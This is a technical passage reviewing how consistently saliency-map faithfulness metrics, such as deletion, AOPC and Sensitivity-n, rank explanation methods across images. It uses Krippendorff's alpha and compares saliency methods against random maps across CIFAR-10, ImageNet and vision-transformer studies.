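Without an interaction, A scores 0.10 higher than B on both images, even though image 2 lowers both scores by 0.40. In the lower half of the table, A gains 0.08 on image 1 and loses 0.08 on image 2, and B does the opposite. The means stay the same, but B now scores higher than A on image 2.

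Noise can also reverse a ranking, and a single run can't show whether a reversal comes from noise or from the interaction. Gevaert and colleagues therefore computed Sensitivity-n 100 times on each of 256 images and compared the variance within an image with the total variance. This shows how much of the variation is noise, but the rest combines the image effect with the interaction. Deletion has no noise if the replacement value is constant and the saliency method doesn't use random numbers, so every reversal then comes from the interaction.

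### Images as examiners

In the testing analogy of Tomsett and colleagues, where the images are the examiners, the network is the person who takes the tests, each saliency method is one of the tests, and the metric does the scoring. They distinguish three kinds of reliability:

| Agreement between | Their name for it | What they compare | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Inter-rater reliability | The rankings of the methods on different images, by one metric | Krippendorff's alpha |
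| Methods | Inter-method reliability | Two methods' scores over all images, by one metric | Spearman correlation |
| Metrics | Internal consistency reliability | Two metrics' scores for one method, over all images | Spearman correlation |

A Spearman correlation replaces each list of numbers with ranks and then correlates the ranks. If there are *n* items without ties, and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks, it equals

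$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

Psychologists also use a fourth kind of reliability, test-retest reliability, which is whether a person gets the same result when they take a test again. Tomsett and colleagues leave it out because their saliency methods and their model are deterministic. But one of their replacement values is a random colour, so a metric that uses it could give different scores on a second run. They suggest that this randomness may be a reason for less consistent rankings.

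They call the analogy imperfect because images aren't interchangeable in the way that examiners assessing the same person should be. We can treat disagreement between examiners as error, but a method may really be more faithful on one image than on another.

Only the first row of the table is about whether the ranking of methods is stable. The correlation between methods mostly reflects the image effect. Suppose method A scores 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 on four images, and method B scores 0.91, 0.69, 0.51 and 0.29. The correlation between the methods is 1 because their scores put the images in the same order, yet each method scores higher than the other on two of the four images. If A instead always scores higher than B but their scores vary independently, the ranking never changes and the correlation is about zero.

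In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, with the edge detector excluded, the mean correlation between methods ranged from 0.13 for single-pixel correlation to 0.67 for most-relevant-first AOPC. Alpha for that AOPC setting was only 0.37.

The correlation between metrics has a similar limitation, because it compares scores for one method at a time. Two metrics that score easy images high and hard images low can correlate strongly for every method, even if one ranks Grad-CAM first and the other ranks it last.

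### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which several people sort the same texts into categories. As Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, the statistic compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement to expect if the values had nothing to do with the items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two values that different observers gave to the same item. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two values in the data, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 if the observers always agree and 0 if their values for the same item differ as much as values drawn at random.

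One of Krippendorff's examples shows why the comparison with chance is necessary. Two observers each label ten items 0 or 1, and they agree on six. But 14 of their 20 labels are zeros, so they would often agree by chance, and alpha is only 0.095.

Here, the saliency methods are the items and the images are the observers. A typical study has a few observers and many items, but Tomsett and colleagues had 10,000 images and at most five methods.

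Alpha also depends on the rule for measuring how far apart two values are. Krippendorff applies four rules to the same small dataset. Alpha is 0.743 when any two different values count as equally far apart, 0.815 when the values are treated as ranks, 0.849 when they are treated as ordinary numbers, and 0.797 under a rule for ratios. Two published alphas are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same rule. Gevaert et al. and Gomez and Mouchère rank the methods on each image and use the rule for ranks.

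Ranking the methods on each image before computing alpha removes the image effect. In the upper half of the table of invented scores, A beats B by the same amount on both images, so the agreement should be perfect. Alpha is 1 with ranks but −0.41 with raw scores, because the 0.40 drop in raw scores from image 1 to image 2 counts as disagreement about each method.

However, ranks discard the size of the differences. A lead of 0.0001 affects the ranking as much as a lead of 0.26. If several methods are almost equally good, tiny differences will decide their order on each image and alpha will be low, even if choosing the wrong method would matter little.

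### Alpha as an average correlation

Alpha takes a much simpler form if every method is ranked on every image and there are no ties. Let there be *N* images and *k* methods, and let *r* be the Spearman correlation between the rankings on two images, averaged over all pairs of images. The derivation has four steps.

1. Under Krippendorff's rule for ranks, the distance between ranks *p* and *q* depends on how often the data contain each rank from *p* to *q*, with the two end ranks counting half. Here every rank occurs exactly *N* times, so the distance is $N|p-q|$. The factor $N^2$ then appears in both $D_o$ and $D_e$ and cancels, which leaves the ordinary squared difference between ranks.

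2. For one pair of images, the formula for the Spearman correlation gives $\sum d^2 = (1-\rho)\,k(k^2-1)/6$. Dividing by the *k* methods and averaging over all pairs of images gives
$$D_o = \frac{(1-r)(k^2-1)}{6}$$

3. The data contain *Nk* ranks in all, with each number from 1 to *k* occurring *N* times. Their squared distances from the mean rank add up to $Nk(k^2-1)/12$. The average squared difference between two distinct entries is twice this sum divided by $Nk-1$, so
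$$D_e = \frac{Nk(k^2-1)}{6(Nk-1)}$$

4. Dividing $D_o$ by $D_e$ removes the term $k^2-1$ and gives
$$\alpha = 1 - (1-r)\,\frac{Nk-1}{Nk}$$

Alpha is therefore slightly larger than *r*, by $(1-r)/(Nk)$. With the 256 images and 14 methods that Gevaert and colleagues used, the gap is less than 0.0003 unless *r* is negative, so alpha is effectively the average correlation between the rankings on two images.

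There is also a way to connect alpha to the five parts of a score. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, considers data in which each value is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item and random error, both normally distributed. For such data, alpha is the share of the variance that comes from the items:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma_\tau^2$ is the variance of the item effects and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the error. Ranks aren't normally distributed, so this is only a guide, but it shows what moves alpha up or down. Here the item effect is the method effect, and the interaction and the noise both count as error. A low alpha can therefore mean that the methods are nearly equal, that their order really depends on the image, or that the metric is noisy. The number alone doesn't distinguish between these.

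### The same metric with different images and methods

Suppose a metric ranks three methods as ABC on the first image, ABC on the second, ACB on the third and BAC on the fourth. There are six pairs of images:

- The first two images have the same ranking, so their correlation is 1.
- Each of them differs from the third image by one swap of neighbouring methods, and likewise from the fourth. These four pairs each have a correlation of 0.5.
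- The third and fourth images have a correlation of −0.5, because B is last on one and first on the other.

The mean is 2.5/6, so *r* = 0.417. With *Nk* = 12, alpha is 1 − 0.583 × 11/12 = 0.47.

The next table shows how alpha changes when we change the images or the methods but keep the rest of the rankings the same. Method D is a useless method that ranks last on every image.

| Images | Methods | *r* | Alpha |
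|---|---|---|---|
| All four | A, B, C | 0.417 | 0.47 |
| Without the fourth | A, B, C | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| Without the first | A, B, C | 0.167 | 0.26 |
| All four | A, B, C, D | 0.767 | 0.78 |
| All four | A, B | 0 | 0.125 |
| All four | A, C | 1 | 1 |

Leaving out one image moves alpha to between 0.26 and 0.70, depending on the image. With thousands of images, a single one has almost no influence, but using a different kind of photograph could still change the result. Hughes shows the same sensitivity in Krippendorff's small dataset, where removing one item that four observers gave four different values raises alpha from 0.74 to 0.86.

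The choice of methods influences alpha just as much. The metric always ranks A above C, so a study of only those two would find perfect agreement, while a study of A and B would find almost none. Adding D raises alpha from 0.47 to 0.78, although the order of A, B and C varies as much as before. Similarly, when Tomsett and colleagues added an edge detector to their four saliency methods, alpha rose from 0.37 to 0.48 for most-relevant-first AOPC with 100 pixels replaced by the dataset mean.

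Gomez and Mouchère estimate the uncertainty of alpha by resampling their images with replacement 5,000 times. The resulting confidence intervals show how much alpha might change with other images of the same kind, but not with other saliency methods, since the methods stay fixed.

This makes it hard to set a general threshold for an acceptable alpha. Tomsett and colleagues say that values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. Hughes's guidelines class values from 0.4 to 0.6 as "moderate agreement", although he adds that the right threshold may depend on the context. In the example with three methods, alpha is 0.47, which is below the first threshold but counts as moderate agreement under Hughes's guidelines. Adding D would raise alpha above 0.65.

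A high alpha also does not show that the ranking is right. If the metric ranked the useless method D first on every image instead of last, alpha would still be 0.78, because the calculation uses only the differences between rankings. A bias in the metric can also produce high agreement. For example, Average Drop favors maps that keep much of the image, so if one method's maps always covered more of the image than another's, Average Drop could rank that method higher on every image. Agreement would then be perfect whether or not that method's maps were more faithful.

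### Certain means and unpredictable rankings

A study can establish beyond reasonable doubt that one method has a better mean score than another and still have an alpha near zero, because alpha measures agreement between images. Adding more images makes the comparison of means more certain but does not in itself raise alpha.

Suppose that A beats B by 0.01 on average, and that the difference is normally distributed across images with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images. With 100 images it is 0.01, as large as the difference, so the study would be inconclusive. With 10,000 images it is 0.001, so the difference is ten standard errors from zero and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

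But A still wins on only 54% of the images, and more images will not change that. For two methods and many images, alpha depends only on the win rate *w*. Two images give the same ranking with probability $w^2 + (1-w)^2$, which contributes a correlation of 1, and opposite rankings with probability $2w(1-w)$, which contributes −1. The average is

$$\alpha \approx (2w-1)^2$$

Alpha is about 0.006 at a win rate of 54% and 0.36 at 80%. It reaches 0.65 only at a win rate of about 90%. A metric can therefore look unreliable by the 0.65 threshold even when one of the two methods is clearly more likely to win.

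This explains how Tomsett and colleagues could find both very narrow confidence intervals for the mean scores and inconsistent rankings. Gevaert and colleagues conclude from the generally low alphas in their study that claims about a whole dataset need a statistical test. Such a test can show that method A tends to score better than method B on that dataset, but not that A will score better on the next image.

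An alpha near zero does not always mean that the rankings are random, either. Imagine 100 images, with the ranking ABC on 50 of them and CBA on the other 50. Alpha is −0.007, although the rankings would be perfectly predictable for anyone who could tell the two groups of images apart. Nor would alpha warn us by being strongly negative. Gomez and Mouchère give its range as minus infinity to 1, but for complete rankings without ties it can't fall below

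$$-\frac{k-1}{k(N-1)}$$

because the average correlation between *N* rankings is never less than $-1/(N-1)$. If the rankings on two images are exact opposites, the ranking on a third image can't be the opposite of both. For three methods and 100 images, the lower limit is −0.007, so the split into two opposed groups already produces the lowest value possible. To detect such groups, researchers have to sort the images by some property, such as the class or the model's confidence, and compute the rankings separately for each group.

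## How consistently metrics rank methods from image to image

In published measurements, most faithfulness metrics rank saliency methods quite differently from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues found Krippendorff's alpha between 0.04 and 0.48 with one small network, and Gevaert and colleagues found generally low values across eight datasets. A few metrics are much more consistent, but for some of them this is probably due to features of the maps that have little to do with faithfulness.

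### One network and 10,000 small photographs

Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. The network had three blocks of two convolutional layers and classified 86% of the test photographs correctly. They used only one network and a few methods so that they could study the metrics without the effects of different models and datasets. They scored saliency maps for all 10,000 test photographs, including those the network misclassified.

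The four saliency methods were:

- the Gradient method, using only the size of the gradient and not its sign
- Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value
- deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer and produces only positive values
- DeepSHAP

The baseline was a Sobel edge detector. The metrics were single-pixel correlation and AOPC in both removal orders, and removed pixels were replaced with either the dataset mean or a random colour. The table gives some of the resulting alphas.

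| Metric | Dataset mean, four methods | Dataset mean, with edge detector | Random colours, four methods | Random colours, with edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| AOPC, most-relevant-first, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, most-relevant-first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| AOPC, least-relevant-first, 20 pixels | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
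| AOPC, least-relevant-first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The highest value, 0.48, is well below the usual minimum of 0.65. The 99.9% confidence intervals extend no more than 0.03 from any estimate, so a shortage of images doesn't explain the low values. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that these metrics will not rank the methods consistently on new test images either.

Alpha rose with the number of pixels removed in every version of AOPC, probably because AOPC averages the drops over all the steps, so a single odd drop affects the average less when there are more steps. The longest run removed 100 of the 1,024 pixels. Alpha for most-relevant-first AOPC with the dataset mean was still rising at that point, from 0.34 at 80 pixels to 0.37 at 100, so the experiment doesn't show how high it would have gone.

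Replacing pixels with random colours lowered alpha for most-relevant-first AOPC from 0.37 to 0.13, perhaps because of the added randomness. But it raised alpha when the least relevant pixels were replaced first, most clearly after only 20 pixels. Tomsett and colleagues found this increase difficult to explain, and randomness alone can't account for both changes.

Single-pixel correlation has the lowest alpha in the table, 0.04, which means its rankings of the four real methods on two different images have almost nothing in common. All four methods also had mean scores close to zero, so very small differences may have decided their order on many images.

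### What the edge detector adds

Tomsett and colleagues say the edge detector raises alpha because the metrics rank it more consistently than they rank the real methods. Most-relevant-first AOPC and single-pixel correlation tend to rank it low, and least-relevant-first AOPC tends to rank it high. Their results support this explanation less well for the least-relevant-first order, where adding the edge detector changed alpha by no more than 0.02 in either direction.

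If the edge detector had ranked last on every image, the squared rank differences between any two images would stay the same, but the term $k(k^2-1)$ in the Spearman formula would double, from 60 for four methods to 120 for five. This would halve the distance between alpha and 1. An alpha of 0.37 would become about 0.69, and 0.04 would become 0.52.

The actual values were 0.48 and 0.18, so the edge detector must have beaten at least one real method on many of the images, even by the metrics that usually rank it low.

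### Precise means, scattered scores

With the dataset mean as the replacement, Gradient × Input had the best mean score for most-relevant-first AOPC, and the 95% confidence intervals around the methods' means were so narrow that they barely show on the graph. Tomsett and colleagues point out that earlier studies reported only such means and ignored how widely scores vary from image to image.

For most-relevant-first AOPC, much of this variation is shared by all the methods. Without the edge detector, the mean correlation between two methods' scores was between 0.47 and 0.67, so photographs that scored high with one method tended to score high with the others. For single-pixel correlation, the mean was only 0.13 to 0.18. The choice of replacement value affected these correlations much less than it affected alpha. Random colours seem to disturb the metric's ranking of the methods without changing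 which photographs tend to score high.

Tomsett and colleagues present their results only as an illustration that such metrics *can* be unreliable, and they advise others to run the same checks on their own model and data. Their network was small, and they had removed its bias terms (constants that a network normally adds at each layer) because these cause problems for some saliency methods.

### Eight datasets and fourteen methods

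Gevaert and colleagues repeated the alpha measurement on a much larger scale. They used 14 saliency methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, Grad-CAM and eleven others that use gradients or similar quantities) and more than a dozen metrics. They drew 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets.

| Datasets | Image size | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | Small network with two convolutional layers |
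| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | 32 × 32, colour | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | 224 × 224, colour | ResNet18 |

FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, SVHN contains house numbers, and Places-365 contains scenes. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers, and the number in its name is its depth.

The alphas were published as bar charts, so the results here are comparisons, not exact figures. Most metrics were most consistent on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the two simplest datasets. Image size doesn't seem to explain this, since there was no clear difference between the 32-pixel and 224-pixel datasets. Images in MNIST and FashionMNIST show a single object on a plain background, so they resemble one another more than photographs do, and this may make the same methods succeed or fail across the whole dataset. The two datasets also had their own small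 classifier, so the study can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the network.

Insertion had a much lower alpha than the other metrics on nearly all the datasets, in both orders. One plausible reason is that an insertion test that stops early shows the classifier an almost empty image. If the score barely changes for any method, the ranking depends on tiny differences. Gevaert and colleagues did not test this explanation.

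Their segmented version of Sensitivity-n, which removes random groups of segments instead of random pixels, had a higher alpha than the original on the three datasets of large photographs. Its results also varied less across repeated runs on the same images. So at least some of the disagreement under the original metric probably came from its sampling rather than from real differences between photographs. Using segments may also have raised alpha because a method can find the right region without getting the individual pixels right.

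Changing the replacement value made little difference to alpha in this study, which appears to conflict with the fall from 0.37 to 0.13 on CIFAR-10, but the two studies used different random values. Gevaert and colleagues drew theirs between 0 and 1, and describe their data as rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they applied the values on that scale, the random pixels ranged only from average brightness to one standard deviation above it. Tomsett and colleagues used random colours without that restriction, which is a much harsher change. The studies also differed in their networks, methods and output scores, so this is only one possible explanation.

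Impact Coverage, which measures whether a map marks an adversarial patch, had the highest alphas. Gevaert and colleagues could compute it only for the three datasets with large photographs, because adversarial patches don't work below a certain resolution. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP scored significantly better on it than the other methods.

Part of this consistency may come from the test itself. The patch is a compact block in every image, and it causes the classifier's answer in every successful attack. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP produce coarse maps that can fill a block, while gradient-based maps scatter their highest values. If half of a map's top pixels lie inside the patch, its score is only 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, even if the other half lie just outside. An ordinary photograph has no such block, and the classifier may rely on several small details spread across the image. A stable ranking on attacked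 images is therefore weak evidence about the ranking on ordinary ones.

No metric or group of metrics was the most consistent on every dataset, so a developer can't assume that a metric found reliable in someone else's study will be reliable on another dataset. When Gevaert and colleagues used ImageNet to demonstrate their procedure for choosing metrics, they discarded those with an alpha below 0.3. That cut-off is less than half of 0.65, which suggests how low the values generally were.

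### The same cars, eight metrics

Gomez and Mouchère provide some exact figures for larger photographs. They applied 12 saliency methods and eight metrics to ResNet-50 networks trained on five datasets. One dataset, Stanford Cars, has 196 classes of car, and they evaluated one photograph from each class. (Their preprint still has drafting notes in the text, so the numbers call for some caution.)

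With the ordinarily trained network, alpha was 0.61 for Average Drop, 0.53 for the version of Insertion Correlation that reveals one patch at a time, and 0.07 for Average Drop in Deletion. The photographs, network and saliency methods were the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from the metric. Average Drop and Average Drop in Deletion use nearly the same formula, but with the mask reversed.

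This agreement alone does not justify preferring Average Drop, because it could also result from the metric's bias towards maps that keep much of the image.

They also show that a single metric's rankings can agree only partly from image to image. When deletion was used to rank four perturbation-based methods on 200 photographs of birds, RISE came first on about 60% of them. Chance would give 25%, so RISE is clearly the best choice on average by this metric, but another method scored better on the other 40%, or roughly 80 photographs.

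### High agreement on mosaics

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* reports higher alphas. Instead of removing pixels, Fresz, Loercher and Huber joined four photographs into a square mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes. A good map for the target class should put its positive values on the two target photographs. Precision is the share of the positive values that fall there. Sensitivity is the sum of the positive values on the target photographs divided by the sum of the absolute values of everything on them.

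They built 200 mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, 200 of two similar breeds of mountain dog, and used 10,000 existing mosaics from all the classes of ImageNet. Eight methods produced maps that could be scored for precision, but only four of them give negative values as well, which sensitivity requires. The alphas were:

| Mosaics | Precision, ResNet50 | Precision, VGG11 | Sensitivity, ResNet50 | Sensitivity, VGG11 |
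|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and cars | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mountain dogs | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

For precision, alpha was high when the classes were easy to tell apart and fell sharply when they looked alike. This makes sense because if the network relies on features that two breeds share, a map for one breed also marks the other. The methods then differ little in precision, so their ranking becomes nearly arbitrary.

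Sensitivity ranked the methods very consistently (0.98) with ResNet50 on the same mountain dogs, where the maps were at their worst. This is probably because one of the four methods, B-cos, which uses a specially built network that produces its own maps, gives hardly any negative values. A map without negative values has a perfect sensitivity of 1 wherever it puts the positive ones. B-cos can therefore come top in almost every ranking whether or not its maps find the right dog, which is what sensitivity is supposed to measure.

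The ranking also depended on the network. LIME had the best mean precision on ImageNet mosaics with ResNet50 but the fifth best with VGG11, so even a stable ranking for one network may not hold for another.

On the mosaics, alpha also didn't track the correlation between methods. On cats and cars with ResNet50, the methods' precision scores were mostly uncorrelated across mosaics, with a highest correlation of 0.54. Different methods did poorly on different mosaics, but alpha was 0.88 because the same methods kept scoring higher than the others. On mountain dogs, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had a correlation near 1, while alpha fell to 0.25. Fresz and colleagues consider their metrics reliable enough to help choose a method for a particular use, as long as more than one metric is used. Since these metrics measure where the saliency falls on an artificial mosaic, their higher alphas don't show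 that deletion or AOPC would also be reliable with these networks.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

All these figures come from convolutional networks, mostly of designs that were already several years old when the studies were published. A search for alphas from 2025 and 2026 found none for vision transformers or for vision-language models, which process images and text together. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) surveyed earlier work and found few studies of consistency, each with a limited choice of datasets or models. Recent papers still rely on the older evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, from 2026, cites the CIFAR-10 experiment when it warns against treating any one metric as authoritative, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* cites earlier psychometric tests.

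Most studies that include newer models don't measure how consistently metrics rank methods from image to image. *Saliency-Bench* (2023) has results for a vision transformer, but they focus on the network's own attention maps, and a ranking requires more than one method. Its reliability table contains correlations between metrics for two convolutional networks.

*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) had people rank several methods' heat maps for paintings, and measured how closely the rankings agreed with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.71 for the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve* and 0.62 for a left foot in a painting by Ingres, but low for a vague term such as "lustful". Because W measures agreement between people looking at the same picture, it doesn't show whether a faithfulness metric would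 rank the methods the same way on the next painting.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) may have the most promising material. It benchmarks 17 methods, including attention-based ones, using 20 metrics and several network designs, and analyzes how the metrics rank the methods. It also provides a dataset of the output from each stage. If that dataset includes scores for individual images, anyone could compute alpha from them.

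The older results are a good reason to measure alpha on a new model, but they give little basis for guessing its values for transformers. Alpha depends on which methods are compared, and that list has to change with the model. For example, Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional feature maps, while attention-based methods need a network with attention.

### What a low alpha allows

Tomsett and colleagues found that Gradient × Input had the best mean score for most-relevant-first AOPC under their conditions, but the low alphas mean that its map may not score best on another image.

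We can put a number on how well the average ranking predicts the next one. Suppose we average each method's rank over many images and then correlate those averages with the ranks on a single new image. The expected correlation is roughly the square root of alpha:

1. Rescale the ranks on each image *i* to a vector $z_i$ with mean 0 and length 1. The correlation between two images' rankings is then the product $z_i \cdot z_j$, and its average over all pairs is approximately alpha.
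2. Let $\bar z$ be the average of these vectors. With many images, $\bar z \cdot \bar z$ is also approximately alpha, so the length of $\bar z$ is $\sqrt{\alpha}$.
3. The product of a new image's vector with $\bar z$ is again alpha on average. To turn it into a correlation, we divide by the length of $\bar z$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha}} = \sqrt{\alpha}$$

For most-relevant-first AOPC, an alpha of 0.37 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61 between the average ranking and the ranking on the next image. For single-pixel correlation, which has an alpha of 0.04, the corresponding figure is 0.20. An alpha of 0.65, the usual minimum, would give 0.81. The average ranking is thus a fair guide to the ranking on a single image under most-relevant-first AOPC, though with frequent exceptions, and is nearly useless under single-pixel correlation.

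Alpha summarises all the methods at once, but metrics may rank some pairs much more consistently than others. A developer who has narrowed the choice to two methods should look at their win rate.

Someone who needs a good map for one particular image can produce maps with several methods, score each on that image and keep the one that scores best, instead of relying on the average ranking. A low alpha doesn't prevent this, because the ranking doesn't have to hold for any other image. But the choice depends entirely on whether the metric is valid for that image, and if the metric uses random replacement colours, a different map might score best on a second run.

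## Whether metrics separate real explanations from uninformative maps

Nobody can directly check whether a metric is valid for a particular image, but a valid metric should rank uninformative maps, such as random values or the output of an edge detector, below real saliency methods. Adding one or more such maps to the comparison is a simple way to test this.

A metric should at least score real saliency maps above random values. If it scores random values above Grad-CAM, we have no reason to trust its ranking of Grad-CAM and RISE. But a metric that always puts random values last may still rank the real methods in the wrong order.

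The test also relies on the real methods being better than chance, and some may not be. Gevaert and colleagues describe a check by Adebayo and colleagues, who randomized a network's parameters layer by layer and recomputed the maps. If a method's map stays the same, it apparently doesn't depend on what the network has learned, and a metric that ranks the method level with an edge detector may be right. So one real method scoring below random values is only weak evidence against the metric, but if most of them do, the problem is more likely to be the metric than the methods.

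A good metric should rank an uninformative map above one that reverses the order of importance, because a reversed map is worse than no information. In the earlier example with regions a, b and c, a random map is equally likely to produce any of the six removal orders. The deletion scores for these orders average 0.556, which lies between 0.333 for the graded map and 0.767 for the reversed one (lower is better). A random map also has a one in six chance of matching the graded map's order, though with thousands of pixels such a match practically never happens.

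Random values are probably the easiest uninformative map to detect. An edge detector marks outlines, which a classifier may well use, and a bright blob in the center of the image often covers the object. Both maps can therefore highlight pixels that matter to the classifier, even though neither is computed from it. This may be why Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector beat at least one real saliency method on many of the CIFAR-10 images.

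### Fourteen metrics and three uninformative maps

Stassin and colleagues ran this test on 14 metrics. They compared nine saliency methods (Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Layer-CAM, Poly-CAM, RISE and CAMERAS) with random values, a Sobel filter and a central blob. They ran 2,000 random ImageNet photographs through ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and the first 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images through another ResNet-50. They ranked the 12 maps of each image with each metric and averaged the ranks.

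Only six of the 14 metrics measure faithfulness. An uninformative map can rightly rank well on the other eight. For example, the blob is perfectly robust because it never changes.

| Property (number of metrics) | What a sound metric should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity (3) | Rank the blob low because it is large; no clear expectation for the other two | The blob ranked low throughout |
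| Robustness to small changes in the image (3) | Rank the blob first, and random values and Sobel low | Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity did so, but Local Lipschitz Estimate ranked Sobel among the best |
| Response to a randomized model or a different class (2) | Rank Sobel and the blob low, because neither responds | Both ranked low, but random values ranked artificially high because they differ on every run |
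| Faithfulness (6) | Rank all three low | No metric did so for every model and dataset |

Of the six faithfulness metrics, Pixel Flipping is the same as deletion, and Selectivity is deletion with square patches. Faithfulness Estimate and Faithfulness Correlation measure the correlation between the map's values and drops in the score. The last two, both called Monotonicity, test whether the model's output improves as the tester adds pixels in order of increasing importance.

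With ResNet-50, Pixel Flipping and Selectivity ranked random values well. Arya and colleagues' version of Monotonicity ranked the blob best or worst, depending on the dataset. The original metric returns only true or false, and it was false for almost every map, so Stassin and colleagues recorded a percentage instead. With VGG-16, the average ranks were all so close that the metrics hardly separated the maps. Faithfulness was also the only family of metrics whose results disagreed completely between models and datasets.

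One or two bad saliency methods are unlikely to explain these results, because random values must beat several real methods on many of the images to get a good average rank among 12 maps. Chance is also an unlikely explanation with 2,000 images.

### Two studies with random maps only

Gevaert and colleagues used a less demanding test. They made one map of random values for each of their 256 images per dataset, and for every pairing of a method with a metric they tested whether the method scored significantly better than these maps. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows:

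1. For each image, subtract the random map's score from the method's score.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their sign.
3. Add up the ranks of the images on which the method did better.

If the method were no better than random values, this sum would be about half the total of all the ranks. With 256 images, it must reach about 59% of the total to be significant at the chosen level of *p* < 0.01. A method whose wins and losses are similar in size can therefore pass by beating random values on only about 60% of the images.

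On the small greyscale images of MNIST and FashionMNIST, most methods beat random values on nearly all metrics. Results were more mixed on larger images, except for the house numbers in SVHN, where DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients (a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses many reference images) beat random values on every metric. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and all three datasets of large photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did better on some metrics, while those three methods did better on others.

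Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the split comes from the difference between coarse and grainy maps. If so, a method may fail to beat random values because its maps are too coarse or too grainy for the metric, which makes the failure weaker evidence about whether the method found what the model used.

Random values did much worse in a study of vision transformers, *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a transformer on ImageNet to produce a saliency map along with each prediction. They then calculated how that training had changed the network's parameters and added the same change to transformers trained on other datasets, so that these produced maps too.

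To test whether these maps were faithful, they compared them with KernelSHAP maps and random values on ten datasets. They used deletion, insertion and two fidelity metrics, which measure the drop in probability after masking the highest-valued or lowest-valued patches. Random values came last on all four metrics for every dataset. The table gives some of the scores.

| Dataset | Metric | Model's own map | KernelSHAP | Random values |
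|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.211 | 0.260 | 0.543 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.789 | 0.717 | 0.415 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.698 | 0.714 | 0.765 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.632 |

The gap between the model's own map and random values is about five times as wide on the traffic signs as on the satellite images for deletion, and more than nine times as wide for insertion. The 40 wins are weaker evidence than 40 independent results would be, because all four metrics mask patches in the map's order with the same replacement value, so a map that does well on one is likely to do well on the others.

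A map can also beat random values without having been computed for the model under test. Yoshikawa and colleagues computed KernelSHAP maps for each classifier, changed the classifier's parameters, and then scored the old maps on the changed classifier. The old maps also beat random values everywhere. On EuroSAT, they scored better on all four metrics than KernelSHAP maps computed for the changed classifier.

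The outcome also depended on the choice of images. The main test used images from every class in proportion to its size. With the first 500 test images of each dataset instead, random values scored better than the model's own maps on all four metrics for EuroSAT, because those 500 images came from only two of its ten classes. On the other nine datasets, the model's own maps still scored better than random values in every comparison.

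### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Stassin and colleagues | Gevaert and colleagues | Yoshikawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative maps | Random values, Sobel filter, central blob | Random values | Random values |
| Classifiers | ResNet-50, VGG-16 | Small network, ResNet20, ResNet18 | Vision transformer |
| Images per dataset | 2,000 | 256, all correctly classified | 338 to 492, all correctly classified |
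| What the metrics remove | Pixels or small patches | Mostly pixels or segments | Patches of 32 by 32 pixels |
| Replacement value | Black | Dataset mean | Zero after normalization, which is roughly an average colour |
| Reported result | Average rank | Significance test | Mean score |

The type of uninformative map can't fully explain why some metrics fail to separate these maps from real explanations. The edge detector and the blob are harder to identify as uninformative than random values are, but even random values ranked well under Pixel Flipping and Selectivity.

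The model matters. Stassin and colleagues got different rankings with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, using the same photographs, methods and metrics. But using a transformer does not guarantee that the metrics work. Poolpol and colleagues also used a transformer in their breast MRI study, and when they painted the removed patches black, random values scored about as well as the real methods.

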